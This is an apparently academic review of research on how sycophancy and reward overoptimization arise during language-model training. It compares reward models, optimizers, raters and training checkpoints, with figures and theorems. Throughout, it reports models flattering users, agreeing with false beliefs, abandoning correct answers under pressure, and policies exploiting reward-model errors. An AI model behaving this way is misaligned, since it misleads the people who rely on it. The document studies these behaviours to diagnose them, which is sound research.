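Models trained with direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, also get worse when they are optimized too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, fits GPT-4's judgments of models trained with such methods. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

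Removing the reward model from the pipeline doesn't remove the type of error that reward models make, because the policy still has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons and can do so badly. Smaller models, and models allowed to change less during training, relied more on simple features such as length. But adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only cause. One weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4 was the judge, and its approval could fall without people's approval falling too.

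### Retraining on fresh judgments

If quality falls because the policy has moved into territory the reward model doesn't know, then collecting new judgments there should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. If developers split the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score should be higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

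The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added across rounds. Retraining does not reduce the losses that $\alpha$ reflects, such as those from ordinary noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they had the latest policy answer 1,000 prompts twice, labeled the pairs with the gold model, trained a new proxy, and ran PPO again. After one round, optimizing beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats drove the gold score below that round's starting level and into negative numbers. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds,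 and a little overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but the last proxy then had four times as much data as the first, which could explain the improvement. When each proxy used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the policies still did much better than after one round. Since the amount of data stayed constant, the benefit must have come at least partly from judging the kinds of responses that the latest policy wrote, as the explanation based on unfamiliar text predicts.

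Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results when they started each round from the supervised model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A developer who repairs the reward model and still sees the bad behavior therefore can't rule out the original reward model as the cause, because the policy may have kept behavior it learned under it.

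Repeated rounds of human feedback and retraining could help show whether a failure comes from the reward model or the raters. Suppose a policy has become flattering. The developer could collect new human comparisons of its responses, retrain the reward model with them, and train a new policy from the supervised model. If the flattery disappears, the old reward model probably scored it higher than raters would have. If it returns round after round, the raters may be rewarding it, either because they like it or because they believe it.

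### Comparing several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same preferences but with different random seeds. If their scores for a response differ, the preference data did not determine its score. A policy that exploits one model's quirks should therefore gain little on the others' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing for one reward model could fail to raise the score from another. Both models were trained on the same data, so the difference can't come from the raters.

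Developers can also train against the whole ensemble, for example by using the lowest score that any member gives. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that conservative rules like this one eliminated overoptimization in its best-of-n experiments. With PPO, these rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The penalty helped more here than in the earlier gold-model experiments, perhaps because the ensemble had already removed the errors that were easiest to exploit.

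Full ensembles of reward models take a lot of compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under ordinary PPO, then trained a single reward model with three separate output layers. This model worked about as well as an ensemble of three complete models.

An ensemble provides little protection against mistakes that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate some forms of reward hacking. Agreement among reward models is therefore much harder to interpret than disagreement. The models may all have learned a real rater preference, learned an error that raters often make, or generalized incorrectly in the same way from the same incomplete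 data. Only new human judgments of the responses they agree on can distinguish the last possibility from the other two.

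## Changing the optimizer while keeping the reward

Researchers can apply best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to the same reward model and compare the results. If both methods make a policy more sycophantic, the shared reward is the likely cause. If only one does, the cause is more likely to be that method or the prompts it used.

The complementary test is to keep the optimizer and replace the reward model. If the sycophancy disappears, the old reward was at least part of the cause. If it stays, the two rewards may share a flaw, or the cause may be the optimizer or the starting policy.

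Best-of-n sampling is convenient for both tests because it needs no extra training and works with almost any model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). But a fair comparison of optimizers must also use the same starting policy and prompts, which is harder than it sounds.

### Two optimizers and one reward model

Sharma and colleagues used both methods with the reward model that Anthropic had built to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, and its training data included the comparisons in their regression. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

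- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive a model's comments on an argument are when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is how much a user's tentative opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model analyzes a famous poem under the wrong poet's name, supplied by the user, without mentioning the right one.

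"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured sycophancy under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n sampling, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful generated 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model's scores determined the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose.

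Mimicry therefore fell with one optimizer and rose with the other. This suggests that the reward model did not cause the rise, but the evidence is limited because the two tests also started from different policies and used prompts differently. Best-of-n sampling chose among responses to the poem questions, whereas reinforcement learning trained the policy on Anthropic's general mix of prompts and the poem questions tested it afterward. If users in that mix were usually right, the policy could have earned reward by accepting what they said and then applied the same habit to misattributed poems. Mimicry could then rise even if the reward model always gave a higher score to responses that corrected the poet's name.

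In a cleaner comparison, researchers would train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts, one with reinforcement learning and the other to imitate the best-of-n winners. They would then test both copies on the poems.

Sharma and colleagues also examined reinforcement learning with a different reward model, which had 52 billion parameters and was trained partly on the same human comparisons. In this run, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both runs, so it is the best candidate for an effect of the shared preference data. The evidence is weak, though, because the policies differed as well as the reward models.

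Their cleanest comparison changed only the reward. Before the Claude 2 reward model scored a response, the researchers inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-n sampling consistently chose less sycophantic responses with this modified reward model than with the ordinary one. The reward model could therefore detect many of the sycophantic responses, but its ordinary scores gave that information too little weight. The experiment doesn't show whether it had learned this weighting from its raters. Raters who try to judge what each user wants might also change their verdicts after reading such a request.

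### Choosing from 4,096 responses

In another reward swap, Sharma and colleagues instructed the helpful-only model to agree with each of their 266 misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each. They compared the responses chosen by the Claude 2 reward model with those chosen by an oracle, an idealized scorer that always ranks truthful responses first. Claude 2 itself judged whether each chosen response refuted the misconception.

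Selecting responses with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy, but much less than selecting them with the oracle. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected with the reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected with the oracle.

The policy, the prompts and the number of samples were the same, so the 50-point difference comes from the reward. The other 25% comes from the policy, because the oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 responses is truthful, and no reward model could pick a truthful response from those samples. A policy that writes a truthful response once in every 5,900 attempts has an even chance of producing at least one in 4,096.

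These percentages are rough. The hardest of the eight groups contains only about 33 misconceptions, so 25% is about eight of them. Claude 2 was also an unreliable judge of this group, because it had found these misconceptions the most plausible.

The 75% figure also doesn't mean that the reward model generally scored sycophantic responses higher. A reward model that favors truthful responses on average can still select mostly sycophantic ones if the policy rarely writes anything truthful. Suppose the policy writes a truthful response 0.1% of the time, and the scores of both kinds of response follow normal distributions with the same spread, but truthful responses average one standard deviation higher. Among 4,096 samples, about four will be truthful and the rest sycophantic. With so many more sycophantic responses, one of them will usually have the highest score. Selecting the highest-scoring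 sample would raise the share of truthful responses from 0.1% to only about 2%.

The quality of the truthful responses matters too. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to compare polished sycophantic responses with corrections. When the correction gave no details, the sycophantic response scored higher 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A policy instructed to agree may write few good explanations for the reward model to select.

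### Which responses gain from optimization

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimizing against a fixed reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The exact solution for reinforcement learning multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}/Z$. The average of $g$ under the new policy is therefore the starting policy's average of $g\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ gives their first theorem:

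$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r_\phi/\beta}\right)$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average weight $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ than the others, and agreement then increases. Under very light optimization, the weight is almost linear in the score. They use this in their second theorem to show that, in this case, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections.

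The third theorem covers best-of-n sampling. If $u$ is a response's rank from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses, as in the derivation of the KL formula, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; u^{\,n-1}\right)$$

This describes the sampling exactly, as long as there are no ties, whereas real reinforcement learning only approximates the solution behind the first theorem.

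Suppose 30% of a policy's responses agree with a mistaken user, the rest correct the user, and the reward model scores every agreeing response above every correction. Best-of-8 sampling then returns a correction only if all eight samples are corrections, so it agrees with the user $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, of the time. If only 1% of the policy's responses agree, best-of-8 agrees $1 - 0.99^8$, or 8%, of the time. A researcher who saw only the second result might easily conclude that the reward was nearly harmless, though it is equally bad in both cases.

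Reinforcement learning can raise the same 1% rate of agreement much further. If agreeing responses score five points higher than corrections and $\beta$ is 1, the exact solution agrees 60% of the time. Best-of-n sampling would need about 91 samples per prompt to match that. In practice, reinforcement learning makes a rewarded response slightly more common at each step, so later batches contain more of it, while best-of-n sampling keeps drawing from the original policy. A failure that appears only under reinforcement learning can therefore still come from the reward.

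### How the same reward can have opposite effects

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. The two methods can therefore move a policy in opposite directions even with the same reward, starting policy and prompts.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few corrections score far above everything else. For example, suppose half of the starting policy's responses agree with the user and all score about 1. The other half correct the user. 99% of these corrections score about 0 and 1% score about 10. Small differences in score break any ties.

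| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 4 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 2 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 5.1 | 1% |
| Best of 8 | 1.2 | 96% |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 1% |

A batch of eight responses rarely contains one of the excellent corrections, so an agreeing response usually scores highest. Reinforcement learning with $\beta$ = 2 moves the policy about as far but makes those corrections much more common, because their scores are so high. A researcher who compared these two settings would find sycophancy under only one optimizer and might conclude that the reward isn't the cause, although its scores fully explain the result. Light reinforcement learning also increases agreement, and taking the best of 1,000 almost eliminates it, so either method can increase or reduce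 agreement depending on how strongly it optimizes.

The example gives another reason not to compare the two methods at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that they looked more alike at equal proxy reward-model scores, although reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later reached a higher peak gold score. Matching scores doesn't solve the problem in the invented example, where reinforcement learning with the same average score as best-of-8 sampling would agree 53% of the time, not 96%. Researchers should therefore compare the methods at several levels of optimization.

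The distance between scores also complicates reward swaps. If a developer divides every score by 100, best-of-n sampling makes the same choices. But with $\beta$ fixed at 1, a five-point lead that used to multiply a response's odds by 148 now multiplies them by 1.05, so reinforcement learning hardly changes the policy.

Developers often rescale rewards to avoid this, but a reward model can still give nearly equal scores to the responses that a particular policy usually produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is then slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. Its lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. How well the same reward model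 separates responses may differ between policies.

If training with a new reward model produces a less sycophantic policy, the policy may simply have learned less from that training. Researchers can check this by testing whether it still improved at the things the new reward was meant to train.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The first three theorems take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues then ask when raters' choices will produce a reward that favors agreement. They draw an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ at random from the starting policy and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one:

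$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

They call this the mixed-pair bias statistic. They prove in their fourth theorem that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses. If raters favor agreement by this measure, light optimization will increase agreement.

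The statistic can be negative even if raters choose the agreeing response most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are tactful and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing response in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the fawning responses lose so heavily. Light optimization would slightly reduce agreement, mainly by removing the fawning responses, but heavy optimization would increase it because the tactful agreeing responses score highest.

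Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The fifth theorem allows for this. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{average score gap} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the correction term is 0.22. The theorem then guarantees that the reward favors agreement only if raters favor it by more than 0.22, which is equivalent to choosing it about 56% of the time in every pair. Shapira and colleagues also give an example with four responses in which $B(x)$ is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model scores corrections slightly higher than agreement on average. Unlimited data wouldn't prevent this type of error, because the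 reward model's formula can't represent the raters' choices.

### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. A prompt has a positive tilt if the agreeing responses have the higher average score.

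Roughly 30 to 40% of prompts had a positive tilt, with a similar share for all three reward models, so the reward favored correction on most prompts. The instructions may have affected these results by changing the style of the responses as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement also wasn't always a mistake. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their example prompts asks for the model's favorite color.

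They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by whether their tilt was positive or negative and applied best-of-n sampling to a different policy, which was not told to agree or correct. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones, as predicted.

The same reward model measured the tilt and chose the winners, so some connection was almost certain. The result is still informative because the prediction could have failed in two ways. The responses written under instructions might not have resembled those the second policy wrote on its own, or a few extreme scores might have reversed the direction, as in the example with the excellent corrections.

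The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Shapira and colleagues compared the policy with a public model that began from the same supervised model and then went through PPO. The PPO model was more sycophantic, but they don't report that it was trained with any of their three reward models, so the comparison changes the optimizer but may not keep the reward the same. The increase is also a little surprising, since most prompts had a negative tilt. Increases on positive-tilt prompts may have outweighed decreases elsewhere, or the PPO model may have learned from a different reward or carried over behavior from its training prompts.

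### Where the tilt comes from

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy reflects people's preferences and not a failure of reward modeling. Their theorems show how a bias in raters' choices can pass into the reward, but a reward model that favors agreement isn't enough to show that raters had such a bias. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. A real reward model may favor agreement because it generalized badly from limited data or because it lacks the knowledge to identify the correct answer. Small and large reward models gave similar results, which is some evidence against a simple lack of knowledge, but Shapira and colleagues had no raters judge the same responses.

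Swapping reward models can help separate these explanations if the models share their preference data, since any differences then come from reward modeling. For each task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies.

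Other failures persisted after the swap, even when the reward combined several models. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A bias toward agreement that persisted under the same conditions could likewise be a mistake the reward models share, so its persistence alone would not show that the raters caused it.

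Changing only the raters would test their role more directly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favor agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they are more likely to share the misconception in the prompt. Researchers could have both groups judge the same responses, train a reward model on each group's choices, and optimize the same starting policy against each reward model in the same way. If the policy trained on the prompt writers' choices were consistently more sycophantic across several training runs, the difference would have to come from the raters.

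## Failures already present before reinforcement learning

Replacing the raters or the optimizer doesn't show whether a policy was sycophantic before anyone optimized it. The checkpoint test does. Researchers measure the same behavior in the base model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after reinforcement learning, and attribute to each stage only the change it makes. If $s$ is the rate of the behavior at each checkpoint, then

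$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{base}} + (s_{\text{SFT}} - s_{\text{base}}) + (s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{SFT}})$$

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time after pretraining, 55% after supervised fine-tuning and 60% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added only 5 percentage points, but someone who tested only the final model might attribute all 60 to it.

The main difficulty is that base models continue text rather than answer questions as assistants. Given a user's question, a base model may answer it, write more questions, or continue an argument between two strangers, depending on the kind of document the prompt resembles. The prompt's format can therefore create or hide sycophancy in a base model.

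### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on prompts where a user gives a short biography, states an opinion, and asks the assistant to choose between two answers. Larger models agreed with the user much more often, and the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference. Even large models with no reinforcement learning had a strong tendency to agree. The researchers thought this might be because people in online discussions often share the same views.

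The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) doubted this in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, because nothing in a base model's prompt indicates that this particular assistant agrees with the user. On the same questions about language research, OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and larger models were no more sycophantic. A commenter with access to GPT-4's base model reported 56.7%. OpenAI's later models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic.

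Readers suggested several differences between the tests. Anthropic's prompts ended with the assistant starting to say "I believe the best answer is", and nostalgebraist's did not. Adding the phrase raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Nostalgebraist had also averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Switching to their measure changed little. Readers also suggested that Anthropic's "base" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not.

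Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, got results closer to Anthropic's with Google's PaLM base models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. They point out that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. A small model may therefore fail to agree with the user because it can't identify that option, even if it has a tendency to agree.

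The remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between the models, perhaps in their pretraining text, which outsiders can't compare. Whether a base model is sycophantic may depend on which company trained it.

### Blaming reinforcement learning for something else

Researchers had wrongly blamed RLHF for mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's outputs, in text-davinci-002. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher writing as janus described how the model's outputs had become far less varied than those of the base model davinci. The essay's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and could not remember exactly how the belief that it had became "an unquestioned assumption".

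OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, using text written by people and model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. In early experiments, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF. It also found some cases in which RLHF models gave more varied outputs than base models.

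When a failure appears before reinforcement learning, that counts against reinforcement learning as the cause, but the failure can still come from rater preference or rater error. Training on the outputs that raters liked best resembles training on best-of-n winners, except that people choose the outputs instead of a reward model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* notes that this method used the same human feedback data as RLHF.

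The training method alone also doesn't explain the sycophancy of text-davinci-002. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 in the same general way, and nostalgebraist found it much less sycophantic. The comparison also left out code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series to which text-davinci-002 belongs. Without it, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy was already present before fine-tuning.

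### Sycophancy without preference data

Google's instruction-tuned models provide a cleaner test because Google fine-tuned them on ordinary language tasks phrased as instructions, without preference data. Wei and colleagues found that this training made PaLM more sycophantic at every size. The 8-billion-parameter version repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often on average than its base model. The researchers suggest that the models never learned from the training data to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

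The instruction-tuned models also agreed with claims they could recognize as false. When asked about statements such as "1 + 1 = 956446", all but the smallest disagreed almost every time. When a user introduced as a mathematics professor endorsed the statement first, they tended to agree with it. Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Bard, two products that had been through further training, so later stages may sometimes reduce the problem. (They also reduced it themselves with synthetic training examples.)

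Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 2's policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly discouraged it, but it didn't. The reward model may have scored sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses about equally, or the training prompts may have rarely led to sycophantic responses, leaving little for even a good reward model to penalize.

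### Following open models through training

Several developers now publish model checkpoints from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families with such checkpoints. The factual test measures how often a model drops a correct answer when a user argues against it. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues. The social test measures, among other things, how often a model's advice validates the user or avoids direct guidance. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

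| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
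| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. On the opinion test, that percentage makes their case look stronger than it is, because a model with no tendency to agree would score 50. If we count only the points above 50, Tülu 3 still had 83% of its final sycophancy before preference training.

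The large increases on the social test came between the base model and the end of SFT. Some of this may reflect ordinary assistant politeness, since a model that has learned to sound considerate will validate people more often than one that only continues text.

Omitting a checkpoint can also reverse the apparent effect of SFT. SFT more than doubled SmolLM3's factual score, from 24.5% to 53.4%. The model had scored 65.9% before mid-training, a stage developers often add before SFT that continues pretraining on a smaller, better selection of text. If the comparison leaves out the checkpoint after mid-training, SFT appears to have lowered the score.

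OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method mainly rewards answers that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement is an unlikely direct cause. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared models before and after this kind of stage. In 12 of 13 tests, a misleading hint in the prompt raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the stage than before it.

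Yang and colleagues' results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. The models learned from preferences through direct preference optimization or a related method, and the study didn't test PPO with a learned reward model. In all three families, the preferred responses also activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had been through preference training, so a model that copies their answers can pick up a bias that another company's raters introduced.

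### When the prompt format decides the result

Gupta and colleagues also compared six open base models with their assistant versions, counting how often a hint such as "I think the answer is B" made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested. In the chat format that assistants use, training seemed to increase this switching in four of the six. But four of the six base models got almost nothing right in that format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

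An earlier paper with the same first author, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), gave both versions the same prompts so that only the weights differed. This controls for wording, but the comparison is unfair if one model can't follow the format.

A base model can start following a user's misleading hints in chat after very little training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 on about 200 ordinary assistant examples. In chat format, it then followed misleading hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, although it answered fewer questions correctly without hints. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns in the prompt had part of the same effect without any training, but only when the text was laid out as a chat. None of the 200 examples contained a misleading hint, so they can't have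 taught the model to favor a user's wrong answer. They seem to have made it apply a habit in conversation that it already had in plain text.

### Two kinds of yielding

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that the dispute over base models comes partly from treating two behaviors as one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families.

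The first behavior is deference to a claim in the prompt. A claim changes the model's answer only if its influence exceeds the model's existing preference for that answer. If a base model prefers its answer by 1 unit of log-odds, a user's suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the alternative changes the answer. If the trained model prefers its answer by 4 units and the same suggestion shifts the log-odds by 3, the answer does not change, even though the suggestion has twice as much influence. Counting changed answers would therefore make the trained model look less sycophantic.

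Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested, measured by how much claims influenced the model. They compared pairs of claims, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on its released descendant. Respect for the speaker does not explain all of this influence, because merely mentioning an option had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement of it.

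The second behavior is giving up an answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. Models already gave up answers this way after SFT. Preference training then reduced the behavior in the Tülu 3 family, but each stage increased it in OLMo 2.

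Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about base models. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model families or variants, and in most of them both kinds of yielding appeared before post-training. The models had to judge whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable, but the researchers wrote the first verdict and made the model continue from there. They then compared the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark. They needed the neutral remark as a baseline because one early OLMo 3 checkpoint abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time without any pressure.

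A model may abandon a verdict written for it more readily than one it wrote itself, which could explain part of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues. Another reason is that "base model" no longer has a clear meaning. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion on how often the model abandoned a verdict grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when instruction data was added during mid-training, yet the developers still call the result a base model. In Apertus, another model family, the effect stayed low until SFT and then rose from 10 to 27 points.

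Average rates also hide changes in which questions a model yields on, so a training stage can cause a particular failure while leaving the average almost unchanged. In one scenario, somebody put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. After accounting for behavior without pressure, Huang and Cai found that across six released models, the base model's pattern of yielding explained at most 15% of the remaining variation between questions. The pattern at the checkpoint after preference training explained 85 to 98%.

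### False statements and overconfidence

Language models can make false statements because of pretraining alone. Suppose a base model's training data includes so little about a small museum that 20 different opening years are equally likely. If the model gives each year a probability of 5%, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. But any year it writes has a 95% chance of being wrong.

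Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that false statements originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A grader can apply the first rule perfectly, have no liking for bluffs, and still reward guessing, so the fault is in the rule the developer chose.

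Overconfidence, by contrast, appears to grow during post-training. Yao and colleagues cite earlier findings by OpenAI and others that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes them less so. In their own tests, post-training increased the median lead of a model's top answer by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy rarely changed by more than a few points, except on a test of common misconceptions, where it changed by up to 17. The released models gave their chosen answer a median probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy. The lead grew at every stage in OLMo 2 and during both SFT and preference training in Tülu 3.

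A high median probability doesn't prove overconfidence. A model that is certain and correct on 60% of questions, and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, would be perfectly calibrated, with a median probability of 1 and an accuracy of 70%. The probabilities are also for a single answer letter, so they don't measure how confident an explanation sounds. Still, the results make it unlikely that overconfidence comes entirely from pretraining, even if many of the false statements do.

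### Creating, amplifying or failing to remove a behavior

A training stage creates a behavior if the model rarely showed it before, as SFT apparently did when models began abandoning their answers after a user objected without giving a reason. A stage amplifies a behavior that was already common, as the last stage of OLMo 3's training did with agreement on opinions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which did not remove the sycophancy.

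The size of a change in a behavior is a poor guide to how strongly a training stage favors it. Shapira and colleagues showed that the change also depends on how common the behavior was before that stage. Training that raises a 50% rate of flattery to 88% would raise a 95% rate only to 99%, and a researcher who saw only the second result might call the training harmless.

Skipping a training stage is more informative than subtracting one stage's score from the next. The developers of OLMo 3 also trained five versions with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Huang and Cai found that the base model's pattern of yielding explained between 33% and 94% of the remaining variation in these versions, far more than in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning alone left much of the original pattern in place.

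Even when pretraining or SFT created the behavior, the feedback may explain why it survived. Researchers can check by applying the earlier comparisons of raters and reward models to responses the policy wrote just before reinforcement learning. If raters reject the flattery but the reward model scores it as highly as the corrections, reward-model error helped preserve the flattery.

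## Changing the labels or the training data

The most direct way to find out whether preference data make a policy sycophantic is to change the data and train again. Correlations in the original data are weaker evidence, because responses that agree with users may also differ from corrections in ways nobody measured, such as being warmer or better written. If researchers change only the raters' verdicts and keep the prompts, responses, starting model and optimizer the same, those differences are in both datasets and can't explain why the trained policies behave differently.

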